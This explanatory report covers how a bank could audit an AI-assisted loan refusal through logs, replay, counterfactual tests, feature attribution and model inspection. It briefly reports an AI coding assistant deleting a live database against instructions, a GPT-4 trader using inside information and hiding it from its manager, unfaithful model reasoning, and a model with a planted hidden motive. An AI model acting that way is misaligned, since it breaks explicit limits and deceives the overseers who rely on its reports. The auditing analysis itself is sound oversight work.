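The third condition comes with a short proof. Let π be a rule that a machine can check, and *F*(π) the set of fields needed to check it. If any of those fields is missing from every relevant step in the log *L*, then π(*L*) = ⊥, which means no one can tell from the log whether the rule was broken. Suppose a bank requires clerks to open the original documents before refusing a loan, but its software does not log which documents they open. The bank then cannot show compliance for any refusal, even if it has logged millions of other events.

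The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, so it could not show whether a summary was fair to the applicant. Nian and colleagues do not say how high a system must score on each dimension, and they have not fully audited a working system.

Existing tracing software, which records the steps an AI system takes, supplies only some of these fields. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a pilot on six widely used tracing systems and formats. A program checked an example trace from each for seven properties of a decision.

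| Property | In the loan case | Result across the six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application and documents | 5 complete, 1 partial |
| Policy basis | The lending rule | 3 complete, 3 missing |
| Operator identity | Who was operating the system | 5 complete, 1 missing |
| Authorisation | The limits of their permission | 5 complete, 1 missing |
| Reasoning trace | How the model arrived at its output | Opaque in all 6 |
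| Action taken | The refusal | 6 complete |
| State afterwards | The status of the application after the refusal | 3 complete, 1 partial, 2 missing |

Each complete property scores 1, each partial one 0.5 and any other 0. Traces from Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's Agents SDK scored 85.7%, or six points out of seven. LangSmith and Anthropic's tool-use format scored 71.4%. OpenTelemetry, which stood in for Google's Vertex, scored 42.9%, as did the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

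These percentages do not rank the vendors, as Solozobov stresses. He used one hand-made example per system, bundled with his own software, and no traces from real use. A single line can change a result. The Bedrock example, for instance, scored for policy basis only because one step names a policy called "refund-policy-v3". Real deployments might log more than the examples, or less if a company redacts its logs.

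The universal gap in the reasoning trace needs similar caution. Solozobov counts only the model's own deliberation as reasoning, not a log of which tools it chose, and his scheme classes that deliberation as opaque wherever it occurs. The gap therefore follows largely from his definitions, although it also reflects a real difference between recording what a system did and recording why.

The pilot does show that a trace can exist and still lack what an investigator needs, even in a tidy demonstration. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a trace, if it exists, must contain what is needed. He also applied the scheme to an incident in July 2025, when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding changes. He could recover the deletion and who was operating the system from public reports, but not the policy or permission under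 which the assistant acted. Replit's internal records may have contained both.

### Working from partial records

By May 2026 the bank will probably have lost something, and it still has to say what the remaining records prove. Tallam offers a definition for this. Let *E* be the full set of records for a case, and *E′* the subset that survives. A reconstruction Rec(*E′*) is the set of histories that the surviving records allow. It has to meet two conditions:

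1. What actually happened is always in Rec(*E′*).
2. If *E′* ⊆ *E″*, then Rec(*E′*) ⊇ Rec(*E″*), so additional records can rule histories out but never add new ones.

The first condition makes the reconstruction sound, which means an auditor can be sure that what happened is in the set, even if they don't know exactly what it was.

Suppose three records describe the end of the loan decision. The first gives the score, 583 against a cut-off of 600. The second shows that the clerk opened the summary but not the original documents. The third shows that the clerk approved the refusal. Only one history fits all three records, in which the score was too low and the clerk approved the refusal after opening only the summary.

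If the list of what the clerk opened is missing, there are three possible histories, because the clerk may have opened only the summary, both the summary and the originals, or nothing. The bank can still use the score to prove that the applicant fell below the cut-off, but it can't prove that the clerk checked anything. If the score is missing too, there are six possible histories, because each of the three could have followed either a low score or a passing score that the clerk overrode.

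Tallam requires each record to carry identifiers for the records connected to it. If the approval refers to a list that no longer exists, the auditor knows that a record has gone missing and keeps all three possible histories open. Without that identifier, the auditor might treat the missing list as proof that the clerk opened nothing, and settle on a single history that may be wrong.

Soundness alone is not enough, because a reconstruction that allows every conceivable history is always sound but gives a court no information. In practice, a reconstruction's usefulness depends on how far the surviving records narrow the set of possible histories. Tallam proposes measuring this but reports no measurement. In 1,000 simulated cases, the reconstruction was sound every time. Tallam also reports that the reconstruction never shrank as more records became available, and counts this as meeting the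 second condition, but under the definition the set should shrink or stay the same. The definition is still useful, but this test does not show that the proposed records satisfy it.

Nian and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the logs are gone and only the final text survives. They report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method two of them helped develop. While each AI agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later move a window along the text, score each stretch against each agent's pattern, and look for the points where the writer changed.

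The experiments used teams of four to six agents, connected in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and its reconstruction of which agent followed which scored 0.912 to 0.949 on a similarity scale.

In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% on agent-level attribution, against 0% to 4.2% for rival methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the measure probably requires more than naming the right agent. Even so, a method that is wrong three times out of four would be a poor basis for blaming anyone.

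The method would help the bank very little. It works only if someone built the signal in before the text was written. One language model wrote the whole summary, so its authorship is not in doubt, and identifying the author of a sentence would not show which payslip the model had misread. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot check compliance or repair an altered record, and they leave open whether the signal would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

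### The Reconstruction File

Someone in the bank has to make sure these records exist before a dispute. *The HRAIS Chamber* (García-Maceiras, 2026) proposes an internal committee for high-risk AI systems, with technical, risk, legal and business members and the power to block or suspend a system. The committee would require a Reconstruction File covering the data, the model and its configuration, the transformations, the thresholds, human supervision, the path to the decision and the bank's justification. Under the proposal, a high-risk decision without this file would be treated as invalid.

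Three other documents accompany it:

- The **Exception Ledger** lists every override, with the reason given at the time, the person who approved it, and what the system would otherwise have done.
- The **Causal Chain Map** shows how data pass through the system to a decision and where people can intervene.
- The **Decision Attribution Record** names the systems and departments that contributed to a decision and who answers for each part.

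The Exception Ledger reveals patterns that individual decision records don't show. In one of García-Maceiras's examples, staff repeatedly override a fraud system for wealthy clients. Each override might look reasonable by itself, but together they show that the bank no longer follows the thresholds it approved.

The scheme is less clear about the Reconstruction File. García-Maceiras requires the file before a system goes into use, but also describes retrieving it for a single refused loan. A file that the committee approved before launch cannot contain a later applicant's payslips. The bank would do better to keep one file for each system and a separate record for each decision, with each decision record linked to its system's file.

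He also lists the Configuration Snapshot, which records the model version, thresholds and data sources at the moment of decision, as an addition for more complex systems. His own fictional court case suggests that it belongs in the core. In it, a bank loses because it cannot show which configuration was active when it refused a loan, and the committee then makes snapshots compulsory for every decision.

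Another document, for outside vendors, lists the component, the limits of what the vendor reveals, and the person at the bank responsible for relying on the component. An investigator could use it to find out whom to ask about the former vendor's model, but it would not give the bank access to the model. García-Maceiras does not prescribe hashes or signatures for any of these files, so the bank would have to add them. He describes the committee as experimental, and all his cases are invented.

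### What full records cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost of keeping these records for a lender. Even if each application included 10 megabytes of scanned documents, 100,000 applications a year would take up only one terabyte. The lender can store each model version once and refer to it from every decision. Agents that run for hours and read new documents at each step would produce far more data.

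Privacy is a harder problem because a complete record contains payslips, debts and perhaps details about the applicant's family. Such a record attracts thieves and is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or keeping hashes in place of some content, but acknowledge that they have not established which of these methods leave a record good enough for an audit. Redaction is especially risky because the bank has to guess what a future dispute will be about. If it redacts every income figure, for example, nobody can tell from the record that the language model missed one.

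Deletion also conflicts with hash chains, since removing an old record breaks the links. Tallam says companies can either keep proofs for the records they delete or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. It would be simpler for the bank to store the payslips separately and put only their hashes in the chain, so that it can delete a payslip without breaking the chain. An outsider could work out something as short as an income figure by hashing every plausible amount until one matched, so the bank should add a secret random number before hashing, as in a commitment.

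Full logging can also make the needed record harder to find. García-Maceiras warns of "formalism", in which a bank accumulates documents without becoming any better at defending its decisions. Tallam's identifiers address part of this problem, but the architecture leaves storage, search and retention to each company. For the loan, the easiest precaution is a single case number that every component writes into its log. Without it, the bank's staff in May 2026 would have to match a summary, a score and an approval by their timestamps, even though the clocks may not have been synchronized and the former vendor may have deleted one of the logs.

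## Running the decision again

The bank can use the record to rerun the automated parts of the refusal and check whether they give the same result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) defines replay as repeating an execution under a stated configuration and comparing it with the retained records. The bank has to state the configuration because "we ran it again" could mean the old model on the old data or the current model on today's data. Only a rerun of the old model on the old data tests the record of 3 March 2025.

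### The procedure

For the loan, a replay would go like this:

1. Load the scoring model that ran in March 2025 and check its hash against the one in the record.
2. Load the application, the documents and the credit bureau's reply as the bank stored them that day.
3. Restore the settings, including the software that converts payslips into figures, the language model's prompt and temperature, and the cut-off.
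4. Run each component and keep every intermediate result.
5. Compare the results with the record, under a rule set beforehand for what counts as a match.
6. Trace any difference to its cause.

The second step matters because if the bank queries the credit bureau again in May 2026, the reply will include 14 months of later borrowing. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, which calls outside services again, from a controlled replay, which feeds the system stored replies. A live rerun would show what the bank would decide now. In a controlled replay, if the system sends a slightly different query than it did the first time, there will be no stored reply to match. The bank needs a rule for that case, such as stopping the replay and reporting the mismatch.

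If the replay returns a score of 591 but the record has 583, the bank should compare the intermediate results in order. If the monthly income already differs after conversion, the conversion software has probably changed, and the bank can feed the stored figures directly into the model to see whether it returns 583. If the inputs match but the score doesn't, the bank has loaded the wrong version of the model, the software that runs the model has changed, or the record is wrong. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, automated this search by storing a hash at every stage, so the first hash that differs shows which stage to check.

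The scoring model should return the same number every time. Most of these models apply a fixed formula with no random step, and any rounding differences are far too small to move a score from 583 to 600. A match is good evidence that the bank has restored the right version, though a neighbouring version might also give this applicant 583. If the bank replays a few hundred other applications from the same week and their scores match too, a coincidence is very unlikely.

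### Why a language model may write something else

A language model writes one token at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then produce the same summary, but in practice it often doesn't.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total:

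(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

The effect on a language model's probabilities is usually too small to change the output, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers used different words from there on. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single flip can change everything that follows.

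*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't control how many other people are using the server. The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to the language model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 put Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab switched to "batch-invariant" arithmetic routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *How Much Determinism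 Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same dependence on batching, both in live services and in offline tests.

Hardware is another source of variation, because different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that run most language models, add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four sets of test questions and three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. More precise arithmetic makes these differences rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers found that the share of near-ties small enough to flip shrinks in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision leaves about a tenth of the flips.

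One model's template inserts the current date into every prompt, so when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date looked like hardware differences on up to 37.6% of prompts. A bank that rebuilds its prompt from the template in May 2026 could make the same mistake, which is one more reason to store the assembled text.

Finally, a provider can change its software and hardware, as well as the model, without telling customers. Suzuki found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each document the same verdict in all five runs on one day, then gave one or two of them a different verdict the next day. A customer cannot tell from outside what changed.

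Temperature zero is becoming hard to get. In October 2026, Suzuki requested it from 14 commercial deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one company's service. Eight rejected the setting, and four accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. A bank that buys a current model may therefore be unable to turn off the randomness.

### Whether smaller models are safer

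In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested how consistent five models were on financial work. The models answered questions about company filings, wrote short client messages in a fixed format, and turned questions into database queries. Each model ran each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical outputs every time. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent in 75% of runs on the company filings and in all runs on the other two tasks. GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in 12.5% of runs on every task, or two runs in 16. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for credit decisions because large models are inconsistent by design.

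The measurements are useful, but later evidence contradicts that explanation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing only the arithmetic routines. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to a 31-billion-parameter model from eight senders at once, and repeated this five times. The output varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on five when batch invariance was off, but all 350 outputs matched when it was on. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) repeated greedy calls to eight models on Amazon's hosted service. The answer changed least often for a model with 8 billion parameters (2.4% of items) and most often for one with 32 billion (12.3%), although the eight included one with 675 billion.

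So the bank should ask how the vendor runs a model before choosing it by size. Perfect consistency over 16 runs is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the true consistency rate could be as low as 81% by Khatchadourian and Franco's confidence interval.

### What counts as the same result

Two runs can reach the same decision in different ways. *Replayable Financial Agents* measures this with AI agents on two invented workflows of 50 cases each. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and escalates it, dismisses it or asks for further investigation. In the other, it handles a database error. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs, with three or eight runs per case, and calculated the share of cases in which all runs matched.

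| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, database errors | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, suspicious transactions | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, suspicious transactions | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, suspicious transactions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The decisions alone suggest good reproducibility in the first row. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only the first also called the tool that alerts a person. The third row shows the reverse problem. In three cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

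Khatchadourian ran the local models eight times and the hosted ones three, so the percentages in the table overstate the hosted Claude's consistency relative to the local models. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree in only 43%. The software also filled in a default decision when it could not find one in the model's answer, and the logs don't show where it did, so some of the agreement may come from the default.

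Suzuki found a similar gap on real documents. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of 14 deployments, five times on each of two days. The deployments had to judge whether public files on blood glucose meters met a regulatory requirement and quote evidence. Every deployment varied on at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. The evidence was less stable than the verdicts. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

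For the loan summary, the bank could compare the facts a clerk relies on, such as each source of income, each debt and the documents that support them. A byte-for-byte comparison would be too strict, because a changed comma would count as a failure, and comparing only the overall impression would be too loose. The bank should choose which facts to compare before the replay, or it will be tempted to pick whichever comparison gives a match.

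### Exact replay on fixed hardware

Suzuki also tested whether a whole process would produce exactly the same results when repeated. The process reads scanned pages, splits the text into passages, retrieves the six most relevant ones and asks a language model for a verdict. Suzuki ran it on 337 documents to produce 776 verdicts, then repeated it after interruptions, in a different order, on another day and on another machine with the same type of GPU. The output of every stage matched byte for byte.

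On a different type of GPU, an H100, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. Some differences began before the language model ran, because the software that reads scanned pages produced different text for ten documents. But 30 verdicts changed among the 650 items whose prompts were identical. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the changes came from the type of GPU rather than the individual machine. The GPU type and the settings of the software that serves the model both belong in the record. One of those settings changed six to eight verdicts when several requests ran together.

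This is the strongest evidence that exact replay is practical, but Suzuki works for the company that sells the system and has applied for a patent on it, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The study also used only one model for its verdicts.

Cooper and colleagues wrote software to remove this dependence on hardware. It fixes the order of additions in the model's largest calculations, so that every GPU performs them identically. Across the same three GPU types, differences disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, a difference remained on one question, or 0.08% of the total. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, all on Nvidia chips.

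### Replaying the rule without the model

A bank may be able to reproduce a decision it based on a language model's text even if it cannot reproduce the text itself. Chejarla's system asks a model a question, asks again with a different prompt, and then asks a different model. A fixed rule compares the answers, accepts the first one if all three agree, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The rule calls no model and uses no randomness, so it always returns the same decision from the same stored answers.

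The decision could be reproduced from its record, but asking the models again did not always reproduce the text behind it. Across 9,600 repeated items, the first answer changed on 7.7%, and the choice between accepting the answer and sending it to a person changed on 5.2%.

The cut-off step of the loan decision works the same way. Given the stored score of 583 and the cut-off of 600, anyone can confirm that the rule led to a refusal. The bank must use the rule that applied when it made the decision. If it had lowered the cut-off to 580 in early 2026, a replay under the new rule would turn the refusal into an approval. Chejarla recommends storing the version of the rule with each decision and sending such reversals to people for review, without changing the old record.

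### Keep the outputs, keep the model, or require determinism

| Choice | What it costs | What it can prove | If the vendor withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the outputs | Storage, and protection against alteration | What the system produced on the day, if the record is intact | Still works |
| Keep the model | Archived weights and software, and machines able to run them | Whether this model can produce such an output, and how often | Works only if the bank has its own copy |
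| Require determinism | Slower running, fixed hardware and fewer models to choose from | That the recorded configuration produces exactly this output | Works only with its own copy and the same type of hardware |

Batch invariance lengthened Suzuki's test by 18%. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab on a small model, it raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Neither delay matters much for a summary that a clerk reads minutes later. The restriction on models matters more, because in practice the bank has to run the model itself, so it needs one whose weights the developer has published. Even some of those models are ruled out. For example, Suzuki could not run Qwen3.8-27B in batch-invariant mode.

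Suzuki considers stored outputs the weaker option because they cannot show whether the approved system still produces them or which past results a change would alter. Those are good reasons for a bank that wants to control changes to its systems. In a dispute over one old refusal, however, the court mainly needs to know what the clerk read, and the stored summary shows this better than a regenerated one. The bank should keep outputs in every case, along with every version of its own scoring model, which is usually a small file. Determinism is worth paying for where a language model's text influences many refusals and the bank can run the model itself.

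An archived model is useful even if its output varies between runs. Suppose the bank runs it 100 times on the applicant's documents and 30 of the summaries leave out the second income. The model could then plausibly have produced the stored summary, which also leaves it out, and the bank has found a fault that probably affected other applicants. If none of the 100 summaries leaves it out, the stored summary looks suspicious, but the bank can't rule out that the model produced it, because a fault that occurs in up to about 3% of runs might not appear in 100 tries.

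### When the vendor has withdrawn the model

Providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, as Suzuki points out, while institutions may have to defend a decision for years. The bank in the loan case has also changed vendor, so by May 2026 it may no longer have access to the language model it used in March 2025.

The bank can still replay every step except the summary, because the scoring model, the conversion of the payslips and the cut-off rule do not depend on the vendor. For the summary, the bank should ask the former vendor whether it has kept the model and would run it under supervision, and request any logs of the original call. Meanwhile, someone can compare the stored summary with the original payslips, which requires no model and is the quickest way to find a missing income.

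Running a newer model on the same documents proves little about what the old model did. If the new model includes the second income, this shows only that a different system could read the documents. The bank can report the test if it labels it a substitute rather than a replay. If the summary is lost too, the bank has to say that it cannot establish what the clerk read.

A bank that is told a model will be withdrawn could use the remaining months to replay a sample of past decisions, store the results, and record how often the summaries changed and in what way. A later investigator would then have at least an error rate for a model that no longer exists.

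### What a matching replay proves

A matching replay shows that the record is sufficient to reproduce the output, but not that the decision was correct. If the language model overlooks the second income every time it reads these documents, every replay will match and every summary will be wrong. Khatchadourian notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) that a wrong answer repeated every time has perfect agreement, and in *DFAH-Bench* (2026) that an agent may repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact. Chejarla found that when the rule accepted an answer because all three calls agreed, the answer was still wrong 5.4% of the time.

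Nor does a match show why the model gave the output, which takes other methods to find out.

A match does not prove the record is genuine either. If someone at the bank had changed the applicant's income, run the model on the false figure and stored that figure with the model's output, the replay would still match.

The bank cannot replay the clerk's decision at all. It can show the clerk the same screen in May 2026 and ask for a decision, but the clerk now knows that the applicant has complained.

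## Establishing why the system decided as it did

Even if the replay works and the March 2025 model returns 583 again, the bank still won't know which facts about the applicant led to that score. To find out, it can change a fact and run the model again, divide the score among the inputs, or read any reasons the language model generated. These methods address slightly different questions, and their results sometimes conflict.

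### Changing one fact at a time

A counterfactual test reruns the decision with one fact changed and everything else as the bank stored it. Suppose the software that converts payslips missed the applicant's second income of €600 a month, just as the summary did. The scoring model therefore worked from a monthly income of €2,400 and debt payments of €700. The bank tries four changes:

| Change | Score | Result with a cut-off of 600 |
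|---|---|---|
| None | 583 | Refusal |
| Income of €3,000, counting the second income | 606 | Approval |
| Debt payments of €450 | 603 | Approval |
| Four years in the current job instead of two | 588 | Refusal |
| A different district | 592 | Refusal |

The score stayed below 600 only because of the low income and the high debts together, so changing either would have reversed the refusal. A letter could accurately blame either one, but only the income leads back to the bank's mistake. The applicant's district lowered the score by nine points. This did not change the outcome here, but it would have for someone who scored 595, and a court hearing a discrimination claim would want to know about it.

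Now suppose the bank also refuses anyone with less than three years in their current job. No single change in the table would then get the applicant approved. If the second income is counted, the applicant's score is high enough, but they fail the job rule. With four years in the job, they meet that rule, but their score of 588 is too low. An investigator who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the facts in the table mattered.

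There is a general rule behind this. Call a set of facts a reason if those facts guarantee a refusal whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of the set does. A set of changed facts *C* can then reverse the refusal if and only if it includes at least one fact from every reason *R*:

*C* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every *R*.

If we count only the changes in the table, the original refusal had one reason, {income, debts}, so changing either fact was enough to reverse it. The job rule adds a second reason, {years in job}, so reversing the refusal now requires changing the years in the job as well as the income or the debts.

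*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often an explanation gives a true reason for a refusal when fixing that reason would not change the outcome. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under seven rule systems, including US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar it. The model correctly named the assets but left out the home, so a family that fixed only the assets and applied again would be refused again. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing a single one almost never helped.

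The strongest models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons. Checking whether the cited reasons were true did no better than chance at finding the explanations that failed, but a strong model could find them when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. The cases came evenly from all the combinations the rules allow, so the study doesn't show how often real applicants face several independent reasons.

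A counterfactual test also needs realistic changes. If the scoring model uses the ratio of debts to income, the bank has to recalculate that ratio when it changes the income, or it will be testing an applicant who could not exist. A score of 606 shows only what the model would have returned. The clerk could still have refused the applicant, and the bank's record of overrides may show how often clerks refused people who had passed.

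The same method works on the documents that went into the summary, though the bank has to run each version many times because a language model's output can vary. If 100 summaries of the file without the second payslip look just like 100 summaries with it, the payslip had no effect on the summaries.

Such tests can reveal influences that nobody would list as a reason. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models past cases alongside each request and changed only the recorded outcomes of those cases. Switching three outcomes from denial to approval raised the approval rate of one DeepSeek model by 39.1 percentage points. Four of the seven models tended to follow the recorded outcomes. In one version of the test, though, recorded approvals made Opus less likely to approve 20 requests and more likely to approve 11. Because the effect differs between models, the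 bank should test the model it used.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four small language models, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The researchers ran each application once unchanged and once with the area's figures replaced by those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four models refused the original version more often. The largest gap was for one group, with refusal rates of 54.7% for the original version and 34.0% for the altered one. When a model refused both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the original, even if its decisions overall hardly differed between the two versions.

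The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as credit history and collateral. None concerns the neighbourhood, so a model that relied on it could only choose "other". The test cannot fully isolate the effect of the residents' ethnicity, because the area's relative income also changed slightly.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates how much each input moves the result away from a reference score. An input's effect can depend on the other inputs, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could change.

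Take a reference applicant with an income of €3,000 and debt payments of €450, who is otherwise identical and scores 618. The real applicant scores 35 points less. If the income changes first, the score goes from 618 to 603 and then, with the higher debts, to 583. If the debts change first, it goes from 618 to 606 and then to 583. The averages are:

- income: ½ [(603 − 618) + (583 − 606)] = −19
- debts: ½ [(583 − 603) + (606 − 618)] = −16

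The two shares add up to the 35-point gap, which makes them easy to report, but they are also easy to misread. The rerun with lower debts gave a score of 603 and an approval. Reading the debts' share of −16 as the number of points that lower debts would have added gives 599 and another refusal. The results differ because the share averages the effect of the debts at two income levels, only one of which is the applicant's. The shares also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference applicant also earned €2,400, the applicant's income would have a share of zero.

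Different methods can also rank the same inputs differently. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared LIME with SHAP on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loans. Eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under both, but the order differed considerably. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. An American lender that had to name four principal reasons could therefore name different ones depending on which method it used.

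The way a bank prepares its data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested sorting applicants' ages into bands while leaving the classifier alone. At most 5.8% of predictions changed, but in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP shares changed greatly while the prediction stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs of the same calculation. The bank should therefore store the reference data, software version and settings used to produce any attribution it sends to a court.

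Even a stable attribution covers only the model's inputs, not what caused them. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a previous default ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs, but defaults also helped determine the loan grade, which ranked second. A letter explaining a decision from this ranking would mention the grade and leave out the default that had lowered it.

Pratama and Tseng also used a small language model to write an explanation from the shares. In the one case they checked, the explanation gave the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture as causes of the risk, although the shares showed that all three reduced it. It also omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest share. One case from a weak model can't show how often such errors happen. But software could have caught these errors by checking that the explanation named only inputs the model had been given, stated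 correctly whether each raised or reduced the risk, and included the input with the largest share.

### Reading the model's stated reasons

A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers, or give reasons afterwards if asked. Suppose the bank's record contains a note from the model that it left out the second payslip because that job had ended. The note would be an easy answer to the applicant's question, but it is more text from the same model and may not reflect what produced the summary.

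Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing, mentioned using the hint less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that these models are more faithful than models without such training. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and reasoning can look faithful while leaving out a key factor.

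A model's stated reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs to write out its steps to reach the answer, a finding that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes from earlier work. The steps a model writes while adding up six months of irregular pay might therefore be decent evidence of how it reached the total. The reason it gives for ignoring a payslip is less trustworthy, because it could have ignored the payslip without writing anything.

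*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models whether each input, such as a borrower's income, would raise or lower their predictions. It compared the answers with SHAP calculations on loan, bankruptcy and licence data. The best model's answers matched SHAP for about 57% of inputs and the worst model's for about 29%, compared with 33% for guessing. The study is only indirect evidence about a contested decision, because it asked the models about inputs in general rather than particular cases. Some of the models' predictions were also little better than chance.

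The bank can test the note's explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes testing a model's stated reasoning by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. The bank would change the payslip to show clearly that the job was continuing, then run the model again several times. If the second income now appears in most summaries, the note has some support. If the income is still missing, the note was probably wrong about the cause.

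### Grading the evidence

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade on financial markets, ranks evidence roughly as an auditor would, with outside confirmation first and the agent's own account last. In one experiment it describes, GPT-4 played a trader who was under pressure and had inside information. Most of the time it used that information to trade, and its reports to its manager usually concealed this, so an auditor who relied on those reports would have accepted a false account.

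The table applies their five grades to the loan, from weakest to strongest. The last column is an addition, because they rank evidence by how far someone can trust it, not by which question it answers.

| Grade | In the loan case | What it can show about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own account | The language model's note about the payslip | A possible reason to test |
| Internal records | The stored inputs, score and logs | Which facts the model received |
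| Re-performance and stress testing | Replay and counterfactual tests | Which changes would have altered the result |
| Model inspection | Analysis of the language model's internal values | Sometimes, what information the model was carrying |
| External confirmation | The applicant's payslips and the credit bureau's log | Whether the facts were right, but not how the model used them |

External confirmation, such as a payslip, is the best evidence that the second income existed, but it can't show why the model overlooked it. To find that out, the bank has to rely mainly on re-performance. Ren and colleagues give an invented example of a complete record for a share purchase, in which only the agent's rationale and confidence are self-reported. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five things they consider necessary for reconstructing a decision: the inputs with their times, the reasoning,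 the link from intent to order, the model's configuration and any human intervention.

### Looking inside the model

Ren and colleagues rank model inspection above re-performance, but that ranking is currently hard to justify for explaining a single decision. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal values represent and how they produce its output. Their methods could in principle show whether the language model represented the second payslip internally but gave it no weight, or never represented it, which is difficult to determine from outside.

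Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool aimed at explaining why a model decided as it did. One copy of a language model turns a set of internal numerical values into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the values from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. In one test, trainers planted a hidden motive in a model. An auditor found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

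The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention things not in the text. Anthropic therefore reads them for recurring themes and looks for other evidence before trusting them fully. A bank could use such a description to decide what to test next, but not as proof that the model had dismissed the payslip. The bank would also need access to the model's internal values, which a customer of a hosted service usually can't see.

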